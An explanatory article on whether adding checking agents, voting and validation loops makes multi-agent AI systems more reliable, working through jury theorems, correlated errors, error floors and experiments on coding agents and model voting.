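# Does adding more agents that check one another make an AI system's output more reliable?

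## What is a validation loop, and why was it expected to make agents more reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, usually with tools such as web search or code execution. In a validation loop, a second agent checks the first agent's output and either accepts it or sends it back to be revised and checked again. Developers add such loops, often with several checkers at once, because single agents make mistakes and a checker might catch some of them.

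Suppose an agent is summarising a clinical trial and reports that the trial enrolled 412 patients. Three other agents read that sentence, and each replies that it is correct. How much their replies support the figure depends on which sources they checked, which the reader can't tell from the replies. If one checker opened the trial registry, another the published paper and another the sponsor's own filing, a wrong figure would pass only if it appeared in all three sources. If all three checkers opened the news article where the first agent found the number, they would all confirm a typing error in that article.

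An agent swarm is many agents working on one task at the same time, often copies of one model, that can exchange messages or results. Each agent starts with a system prompt, which sets its role and rules before the task arrives, so the "researcher" and the "fact-checker" in a swarm may be the same model with different prompts. A verifier is an agent or program that judges whether an output is correct. It makes a false approval when it accepts a wrong output, such as an enrolment figure of 412 when the true figure is 421, and a false rejection when it sends back a correct one. Redundant verification means having several agents check, or independently redo, the same piece of work.

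### Four arrangements

"The agents check one another" can describe at least four different set-ups. The simplest is a vote, in which several agents answer the same question separately, without judging one another's work, and the system takes the most common answer.

In another set-up, a verifier, which may or may not be a language model, accepts or rejects a finished output. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a blog survey of how such systems check their work, gives the example of MetaGPT, a framework whose agents play roles in a software team. MetaGPT runs unit tests on the code. These are an external check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on a language model's opinion. Meiklejohn also distinguishes verifiers that only advise from gates that block the work until it passes.

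Agents can also discuss and revise. Defra, the UK government's environment and farming department, built a small swarm of this kind in early 2025. According to Defra's *Agent swarms*, a coordinating agent directed three specialists to analyse farming policy documents, one for the writing, one for missing information and one for ambiguous wording. A human reviewer approved the analysis or sent it back. The agents shared the full conversation history so that each could build on what the others had found, but this also meant that earlier opinions partly shaped later ones. For CAMEL, an early system of two agents in dialogue, the only feedback signal Meiklejohn lists is the partner's agreement.

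Finally, a loop can repeat any of these until some condition holds, and its reliability depends a lot on that condition. The condition can be an external check, as in "Keep fixing the code until the type checker reports no errors," or agreement, as in "Keep going until the answers converge." If the loop instead ends when a verifier approves, a wrong output has several chances to be accepted. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves 20% of the wrong outputs it sees, each time independently, and the working agent keeps submitting wrong ones. The chance that the loop has accepted a wrong output is 20% after one round and about 67% after five.

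### A current product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers all of this as "dynamic workflows". Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, describes a workflow as a script that the Claude model writes for the task. The script starts and coordinates many agents, by default up to 16 at once and 1,000 per run. One built-in workflow, for research questions, resembles the clinical-trial example. Agents search the web from several angles, fetch the sources and compare them. The workflow then holds a vote on each claim and drops those that fail. If the verifiers cannot check a claim, for instance because of a technical error, the final report lists it as unverified rather than refuted, which is sensible because a check that never ran gives no evidence either way.

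Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, describes a design in which some agents work from independent angles, others try to refute what they found, and the run repeats "until the answers converge". According to the announcement, this lets a workflow reach results that a single pass cannot. Its main example is a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Hundreds of agents wrote roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, with two reviewers on each file, and a loop repeatedly built and tested the code and fixed the failures. The port took eleven days and passed 99.8% of the existing test suite, though it was not yet in production. The result is impressive, but it is hard to credit to the reviewers in particular, because the tests already provided a large external check and the announcement reports no comparison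 run without the reviewing agents.

A narrower argument for a separate checker comes from Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), which reports that Claude tends to prefer its own results when it judges them and recommends giving the judging to another agent with its own context. This supports moving the check to another agent but doesn't by itself justify five checkers, and the same article says most traditional coding tasks don't need that many reviewers. Unless the user or the script assigns another model, Anthropic also runs every agent in a workflow on the model of the user's session, so the agent that makes a claim and the agents that try to refute it are copies of one model with different instructions.

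### Where the expectation came from

The belief that more judges make fewer mistakes is much older than language models, and it has a theorem behind it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that decides between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. Let each voter be right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

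$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. With three voters and $p = 0.7$, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each voter's accuracy stays at 0.7, the majority is right 83.7% of the time with five voters and 95.0% with fifteen.

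Owen, Grofman and Feld state that if $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with every added pair of voters and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ falls towards 0, and if $p$ is exactly one half, adding voters doesn't change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the share of correct ones settles near $p$, so if $p$ is more than half, a majority will almost certainly be correct. The same mechanism makes a large panel less reliable than a single voter when $p$ is below one half. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of fifteen is right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for one voter.

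Engineers arrived at the same formula from another direction. John von Neumann's lectures on building reliable machines out of unreliable parts, published as von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, introduced a "majority organ", a component that outputs whatever most of its inputs say. Ten years later Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out what this would do for computers in space and military use, where nobody could make repairs during operation. Three identical modules do the same job and a voting circuit passes on the majority output. If each module works with probability $R_M$, the trio works with probability

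$$R = R_M^3 + 3R_M^2(1-R_M) = 3R_M^2-2R_M^3,$$

which is Condorcet's three-person jury again. For a module that works 99% of the time, failures drop from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

Two of Lyons and Vanderkulk's findings apply well to agents. The first is that redundancy helps most when the parts are already good, and does harm when each module's reliability, $R_M$, is below 0.5. The second is that the voting circuits that check the modules can also fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37% chance of surviving its mission, and voting circuitry with a reliability of 0.999 for each module. Splitting the computer into more triplicated modules raised its reliability to a peak of about 0.988, at around 1,000 modules. Beyond that, the growing number of imperfect voting circuits lowered it again.

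*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied voting to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Models had usually produced a single answer by choosing the most likely continuation at each step. Self-consistency instead samples varied reasoning paths from the same model and keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. It needs no further training and no second model. The paper reported gains on all four models it tested, across all its tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the result made voting look like an easy way to improve accuracy.

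Voting over free-form answers does not exactly fit Condorcet's two-option set-up. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes List and Goodin's extension to many options, in which each voter no longer needs a better-than-even chance of choosing the right answer, but only has to be more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. This suits questions where mistakes vary widely and correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

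### The assumption underneath

The predicted gains in reliability in all of these cases depend on errors being independent. Two judges err independently when the chance that both are wrong equals the product of their separate chances of being wrong, so one judge's mistake makes the other's no more or less likely. Condorcet's theorem assumes this, and so do Lyons and Vanderkulk, who studied components that wear out or burn out. The vote would not catch a design mistake copied into all three modules. The self-consistency method can run without the assumption, but expecting its accuracy to rise as a Condorcet jury's does requires it.

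Voters who never influence one another can still go wrong together, because they have seen the same evidence or learned to reason in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that voters are independent because they don't communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Every juror who pays attention to the footage will tend to convict, so adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely. The three agents with the faulty news article are in the same position, even if they run on separate machines and exchange no messages. Copies of one model also share the habits they learned in training, and how much that matters in practice is an empirical question.

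### What "more reliable" means

A verifier should be judged on both how many wrong outputs it accepts and how many right outputs it rejects, since one that rejects everything lets no errors through but is useless. Adding agents makes a system more reliable if the system accepts fewer wrong outputs at a stated rate of rejecting right ones. Condorcet's theorem uses a single error rate because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* points out, Condorcet implicitly assumed that each juror was as likely to convict the innocent as to free the guilty. There is no reason to expect a language model told to find fault, or one told to be helpful, to make both kinds of error at the same rate.

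To illustrate the trade-off with invented but reasonable numbers, suppose three verifiers each approve 20% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for acceptance | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier approves | 20% | 10% |
| At least two of three approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
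| Any one of three approves | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The majority rule improves on a single verifier in both columns. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false approvals but rejects more than a quarter of the correct outputs. Accepting an output when any one verifier approves it lets through more wrong outputs than using a single verifier. The last three rows all add two checkers, so the different results come from the rule for combining their verdicts.

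Suppose the first agent gets 70% of figures like the 412 patients right. At these rates, one confirmation raises the chance that 412 is correct from 70% to about 91%, and three independent confirmations raise it to 99.5%. If the three checkers would always return the same verdict, the second and third confirmations add nothing, and the chance stays at about 91%.

Agreement is the share of agents that give the same answer or verdict, and anyone can compute it from the outputs alone. Correctness, however, depends on a fact outside the group, here the number of patients who enrolled, and estimating a verifier's error rates requires cases where someone already knows that fact. Some tasks may have no such fact. For example, a panel of agents can pick a name for a software tool by tournament, but it is hard to say what would count as a false approval.

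High agreement can still be useful evidence when the errors are independent enough, but it can also mislead. *Your Pipeline Is Laundering*, a blog essay from May 2026, recounts a software defect that Anthropic described in a postmortem. The defect got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use, and took over a week to find. The essay explains such cases by arguing that each step builds on the assumption it inherits. One agent reports something as a possibility, the next agent's summary drops the "might", and a later agent puts the result in a table. By then the code, tests and documentation agree because they are based on the same guess. The essay offers no measurements of how often this happens and no data for its claim that several agents make the problem at least ten times worse. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and counting approvals would not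 reveal it.

Defra's team built its swarm on the hypothesis that specialist agents building on each other's findings would produce better analysis than one agent alone. The prototype ran as designed, but the team acknowledged that it could not tell whether the hypothesis was true, because it had tested only two variants of Claude and had not yet defined how to benchmark the quality of the analysis.

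## How much error can more checkers remove in principle?

Three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, and that err independently, produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. Five produce one 0.9% of the time. The gain is smaller when agents tend to fail on the same questions, and working out how much smaller requires a measure of that tendency. The usual one is the error correlation, $\rho$. If each agent is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then for any two of them

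$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which both agents fail, minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. Dividing by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ makes $\rho$ equal to 1 when the two agents always fail together. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\rho = 0.3$, both agents are wrong on 3.7% of questions, compared with 1% under independence. When one agent is wrong, the other has a 37% chance of being wrong on the same question.

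### A shared mistake sets a floor

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, analyse a simple kind of dependence called a common shock. On a fraction $\rho$ of questions, all the agents return copies of one answer, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. On the remaining questions each agent errs independently, again with probability $\varepsilon$. In the clinical-trial example, the copied answers would come from the occasions when every checker opens the same news article. Each agent's overall error rate is still $\varepsilon$, and the correlation between any two agents comes out at exactly $\rho$. For an odd number of agents $N$, the majority is wrong with probability

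$$E_N=\rho\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}.$$

The first term covers the questions with a copied wrong answer, where voting changes nothing. The sum is Condorcet's formula, written for wrong votes instead of right ones, and it shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. That leaves $\rho\varepsilon$, the error floor, which remains however many agents of the same kind join the vote.

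With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 10\%$ per agent and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the floor is 3%. A group of three agents is wrong $0.03 + 0.7 \times 0.028 = 5.0\%$ of the time, a group of five 3.6%, and a group of nine 3.1%. Going from one agent to five therefore removes 6.4 percentage points of error, and adding more agents can remove at most another 0.6. Changing the five agents would reduce error further than adding more. Halving their correlation to 0.15 lowers the group's error to 2.2%, and halving each agent's error rate instead lowers it to 1.6%.

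The formula counts a vote as lost whenever most agents are wrong. Anchan and Sen point out that this is too pessimistic for open-ended questions on which the wrong answers differ, because the correct answer can still get the most votes. This matters little under a common shock, because the copied wrong answers are all the same.

### The same correlation can hide different floors

An operator who measures $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ can multiply them to get the floor if a common shock causes the correlation between agents. But real agents may be correlated because some questions are harder than others, and then the product need not equal the floor.

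Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs reliable by having separate programmers write several versions and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined $\theta(x)$ as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this probability exceeds the square of the average failure rate by exactly the variance of $\theta$, so the failures are independent only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. The same argument applies to agents. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the dependence between failures.

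Anchan and Sen build their general model in the same way. Each question has a hidden failure rate $p$, and given $p$ the agents err independently. A vote among very many agents is almost always right on questions where $p$ is below one half and almost always wrong where $p$ is above it. The error floor is therefore the share of questions on which an agent is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share where $p$ is exactly one half. The correlation fixes only the variance of $p$ across questions, which must equal $\rho\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Many distributions have the same mean and variance but put very different shares of questions above one half.

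With $\varepsilon$ still at 10% and $\rho$ at 0.3, agents might err slightly over half the time on 14.4% of questions and about 3.3% of the time on the rest. A large enough vote then fails on about 14% of questions, compared with 10% for one agent. If "slightly over half" means 50.1%, the vote becomes worse than a single agent only with more than 60,000 voters, because each extra voter makes the wrong answer only slightly more likely to win on the harder questions.

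A less extreme case is more relevant to the groups people run in practice. In it, agents are wrong 60% of the time on 9.7% of questions and 4.6% of the time on the others, which again gives $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\rho = 0.3$.

| Number of agents | Independent errors | Common shock, ρ = 0.3 | Hard and easy questions, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
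| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Limit | 0% | 3% | 9.7% |

In the last column, the error falls until there are five agents and then rises. The early voters correct occasional mistakes on the easy questions. Later voters mainly make the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard ones, which eventually cancels almost all of the original gain. The floor can also disappear with the same mean and correlation. If agents are wrong 45% of the time on 18% of questions and 2.3% of the time on the rest, no question has an error rate above one half, so a large enough vote gets nearly everything right.

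The pair $(\varepsilon, \rho)$ does limit how bad the floor can be. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, caps the chance that a quantity exceeds its mean by $t$ or more at $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Here the quantity is the hidden failure rate, with mean $\varepsilon$ and variance $\rho\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, and it reaches one half when $t = 1/2 - \varepsilon$. So for $\varepsilon$ below one half, the floor $F$ satisfies

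$$0\le F\le\frac{\rho\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\rho\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+(1/2-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For the running example, the upper limit is $0.027/(0.027+0.16) = 14.4\%$, which is the source of the first hard-question example. The range narrows when agents are more accurate and less correlated. For a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, Anchan and Sen calculate a common-shock floor of 0.7% and an upper limit of 3.1%.

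Rearranging the bound gives a useful test. It guarantees that a sufficiently large vote will beat one agent, whatever the pattern of dependence, if

$$\rho<\left(\frac{1/2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

The threshold is about 0.20 at a 10% error rate and only 0.08 at 30%. Above the threshold, a vote may still help, but these two numbers aren't enough to guarantee it. The model also assumes that the agents are interchangeable, so it can't be used to predict whether a group beats its best member when some members are much better than others.

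This arithmetic predates language models. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, studied juries whose votes are correlated. A companion paper, *Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Light of de Finetti's Theorem*, approached majority voting through de Finetti's theorem, which underlies the hidden-rate model. By this theorem, an infinite sequence of voters whose order makes no difference behaves as if somebody first drew a failure rate at random and each voter then erred independently at that rate.

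Kaniovski (2008) shows that the form of dependence between jurors matters a great deal. In one of his models, enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size and better after that, the reverse of the pattern in the table. In another, the correlation has no effect on how often the jury is right. He therefore also calculates the highest and lowest accuracy a jury could have with a given competence and dependence structure.

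### What an "effective number" of voters measures

Recent papers on panels of language-model judges often summarise correlation as an effective number of voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, five agents count as 2.3 independent ones, fifteen count as 2.9, and no panel can count as more than $1/\rho = 3.3$. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. If each vote has variance $v$, the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $v/n$. Correlation raises this to $v(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

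The number is therefore right for error bars. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses it this way for ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206, and reports that a test treating their votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85.

A majority vote, however, fails when more than half of the agents are wrong, and the chance of that depends on the whole distribution of failures. The common-shock and hard-question columns of the table have the same effective number of voters in every row, but their errors at fifteen agents are 3.0% and 7.7%. The effective number also doesn't reflect how often each agent errs. If $\rho$ is 0.3, agents that err 10% of the time and agents that err 1% of the time have the same ceiling of 3.3 effective voters, but their common-shock floors are 3% and 0.3%.

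Panels with similar numbers of effective votes can differ in how much they improve on their best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 2.2 effective votes among nine models on a language-inference task and no meaningful gain over the best single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found about 2.6 effective votes among 21 judge configurations, and that panel outperformed every one of its members. A small effective number is a good warning that the votes overlap, but to find the error floor, an operator has to count how often most of the agents are wrong together on cases with known answers. In Kohli's count, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

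### Checkers in series

In many validation loops, the agents inspect a claim in turn and any of them can reject it. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims are wrong. No checker can detect half of those errors, perhaps because the mistake is in a source they all trust. Each checker catches 80% of the detectable errors, independently of the others, and wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims.

The first checker catches 4 of the 5 visible errors, so 6 wrong claims remain. The second has an 80% chance of catching the one visible error left, and each later checker has the same chance if that error is still there.

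| Checkers | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims rejected, out of 90 | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| One | 6 | 4.5 (5%) | 6.6% |
| Two | 5.2 | 8.8 (9.8%) | 6.0% |
| Three | 5.04 | 12.8 (14.3%) | 6.1% |

For every hundred claims, the third checker rejects 0.16 wrong ones and about four correct ones, which makes the accepted claims slightly less accurate overall. A new checker improves accuracy only if it rejects a larger share of the remaining wrong claims than of the remaining correct ones. By the third round, most of the remaining errors are ones that no checker can detect, so the new checker rejects only 3% of the wrong claims but 5% of the correct ones.

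Requiring two of the three checkers to object before a claim is dropped would help. Under this rule, 5.5 wrong claims get through, but fewer than one correct claim is lost, and 5.8% of the accepted claims are wrong. The five invisible errors get through under either rule.

Anchan and Sen express the blind spot as a reduced detection rate. If a verifier catches a fraction $q$ of failures, and a fraction $\rho_{gv}$ of failures have a cause that the verifier shares with the agent it checks, its effective rate is $q(1-\rho_{gv})$. In the example that is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, which correctly gives 6 remaining errors after one check. The formula describes a single verifier. Applying the 40% again for each new one would wrongly give 3.6 errors after two checks and 2.2 after three. The correct numbers are 5.2 and 5.04, because every new checker has the same blind spot.

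Their model also sends a detected failure back for one retry instead of deleting it. If the retry is wrong 10% of the time, the 4 errors that the first checker caught become 3.6 correct claims and 0.4 wrong ones. With the 6 errors the checker missed, that leaves 6.4 errors per hundred after one round. Retrying keeps more claims than deletion does, but a few of the retried claims are still wrong. The model assumes that the verifier never turns a correct output into a wrong one, which is optimistic for a loop that also sends correct claims back for revision.

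### The combining step can fail too

Eckhardt and Lee assumed a perfect voter. In an agent system, something has to read the answers, decide which of them match and pass on a result, and that step is often another language model. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include it as a component with its own failure probability $\theta_{\text{voter}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{system}}=\theta_{\text{voter}}+(1-\theta_{\text{voter}})\,\Phi.$$

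Here $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two of three agents fail. For three independent agents, each with a 10% error rate, $\Phi$ is 2.8%. A combining step that fails once in a thousand times barely raises the system's error rate above that. If the step fails 5% of the time, the system is wrong 7.7% of the time, and if it fails about 7.4% of the time, the system is no more reliable than a single agent. With the common shock from earlier, $\Phi$ is 5.0%, and the advantage disappears when the combining step fails 5.3% of the time.

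However many agents vote, the system's error can't fall below the voter's own failure rate, $\theta_{\text{voter}}$. Lyons and Vanderkulk found a similar limit for voting circuits, although they could triplicate those circuits. The limit can matter in practice. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that, in the chemical-hazard pipeline they studied, a voter that failed on 5% of demands would largely erase the vote's advantage over the second-best of its three models.

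Tunctürk and colleagues also handle agents of unequal quality, which the common-shock formula does not. They assume that a fraction $\gamma$ of the strongest agent's failure rate comes from a cause that makes all three agents fail at once, and that the rest of each agent's failures are independent. If $\gamma$ is 1, the group fails whenever the strongest agent fails, so it can never be more reliable than that agent. Two weaker agents can also outvote a strong one that is right, so the best single agent is the proper comparison for a mixed group.

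### A claim of near-perfect reliability

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a much more optimistic claim. Their system splits a job into small actions, runs each action on several models in parallel and keeps the majority answer. The target is 3.4 errors per million actions, a standard borrowed from manufacturing. They give the common-shock formula as an upper bound on the error of $n$ correlated agents,

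$$P\le(1-\rho)P_{\text{ind}}+\rho p,$$

where $p$ is one agent's error rate and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error of an independent vote. From this they conclude that eleven agents with 5% error can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

That can't be right, because agents with a correlation of 0.99 are almost copies of one another. Putting 0.99 into the formula gives an error of 4.95%, hardly better than one agent. The mistake seems to be in the algebra. Setting the bound equal to the target $T$ and solving gives

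$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{T-P_{\text{ind}}}{p-P_{\text{ind}}},\qquad 1-\rho_{\max}=\frac{p-T}{p-P_{\text{ind}}}.$$

The paper gives the second expression as the value of $\rho_{\max}$, but that expression is the solution for $1-\rho$, not $\rho$. Under the paper's own bound, a correlation of 0.01 leaves an error of about 5 in 10,000, roughly 150 times the target.

Eleven agents would miss the target even with no correlation, since their vote would fail about 5.8 times per million. Another theorem in the same paper correctly gives thirteen as the number of agents needed at this error rate. Thirteen independent agents fail about once per million, and they would still meet the target with a correlation of up to about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, the lowest value they give. At that correlation, the formula gives an error of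 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million.

The formula also isn't a true upper bound. Its proof assumes that agents either all share one outcome or err independently. In the hard-question column of the earlier table, fifteen agents are wrong 7.7% of the time, although the formula puts the maximum at 3.0%. Anchan and Sen's limit holds for any mix of hard and easy questions, and for $p = 5\%$ and $\rho = 0.08$ the error floor can be anywhere from zero to 1.8%. The system could meet its target under some patterns of dependence, but we can't tell from a correlation of 0.08 alone whether the agents have one of those patterns.

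The system asks for more samples only when the vote is split, so it doesn't ask for any when the agents agree on the same mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share. Their combining step is also unlikely to be reliable enough, because it would have to fail fewer than 3.4 times per million for the system to reach that error rate. It groups answers by the similarity of their numerical text representations, then has a language model choose the best answer from the largest group. Two answers that differ only in a figure, such as 412 and 421 patients, could easily be put in the same group.

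The paper reports that its system achieved 3.4 errors per million in three business applications, but its appendix says the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes that errors are independent. For thirteen agents, that formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4. The paper also doesn't give the number of actions tested. Showing by direct count, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 checked actions with no errors.

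## How often do agents make the same mistake, and what makes a check independent?

The error floor depends on how often separate agents fail on the same items, which only measurement can show. Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment on N-version programming, the voting among separately written programs that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

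Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and the test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

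Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The programs may have shared faults because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. But a shared fault did not always produce shared failures. The cosine mistake caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times.

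The experiment covered a single small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independent failures would overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting was useless. Proponents of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the work inaccurately.

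### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-test screen and then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of them never failed on those inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

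Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in a test, required by the specification, of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake often persisted when the language or the coding tool changed.

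Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average single program to 131 for the majority vote, averaged over every possible group of three programs. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. When two of the three programs contained the same mistake, the majority output was wrong too. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screen ever failed, so using one of them would have worked better than voting, but nobody could have known that before running the million tests. Ron and colleagues generated one program per combination from one specification, so the exact counts would probably change in a repeat.

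### Copies of one model

Agents in a swarm often have more in common than these programs did, because they run on the same model and start from the same prompt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no subject, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, and over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

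These examples show how little variety separate copies can produce when the instructions leave almost everything open. They don't measure how correlated the agents' errors are, because a repeated branch name isn't an error. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether asking a model the same question many times makes its answers more accurate. They used five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, and four sets of yes/no or true/false questions. The sets covered facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and events after the models' training data ended. For each question, they drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly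 a model chooses each word.

They combined the samples in five ways. The simplest was a majority vote. Two others used the model's stated confidence, either taking the most confident answer or giving confident votes more weight. A fourth gave more weight to answers the model expected to be popular. The last, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted. It can help when a minority knows the truth and also knows that most people will get it wrong. For instance, someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may also expect most people to say Philadelphia.

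None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. The table shows the majority vote's results on two of the question sets at the higher temperature.

| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, vote of 25 | HLE, one sample | HLE, vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
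| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Some combinations did improve, most clearly GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ. But BoolQ contributed only 100 questions and HLE only 35, so the margins of error on the votes are mostly between 7 and 15 percentage points. The results therefore rule out a large, dependable benefit but not one of two or three points. On the HLE questions, the models did much worse than a coin toss, and Condorcet's formula predicts that voting won't help in that case. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled all five models and chose the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer, they got 80% of the HLE questions right. On the other sets, that reversed rule did no better than chance.

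The Com2Sense results look even worse for voting, but they are hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples and only 38.9% of majority votes. Accuracy could drop that far only if the samples were fairly evenly split on many of the questions that the vote got wrong. With votes that close, the winning answer should often have changed when the researchers sampled again, but it changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases between the two temperatures.

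Across all four sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the leading answer in 2.9% of 1,575 combinations of question and model. The added randomness mostly changed the wording around an answer that the model already favoured. Using different models didn't make the answers independent either. When more than one model got a question wrong in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

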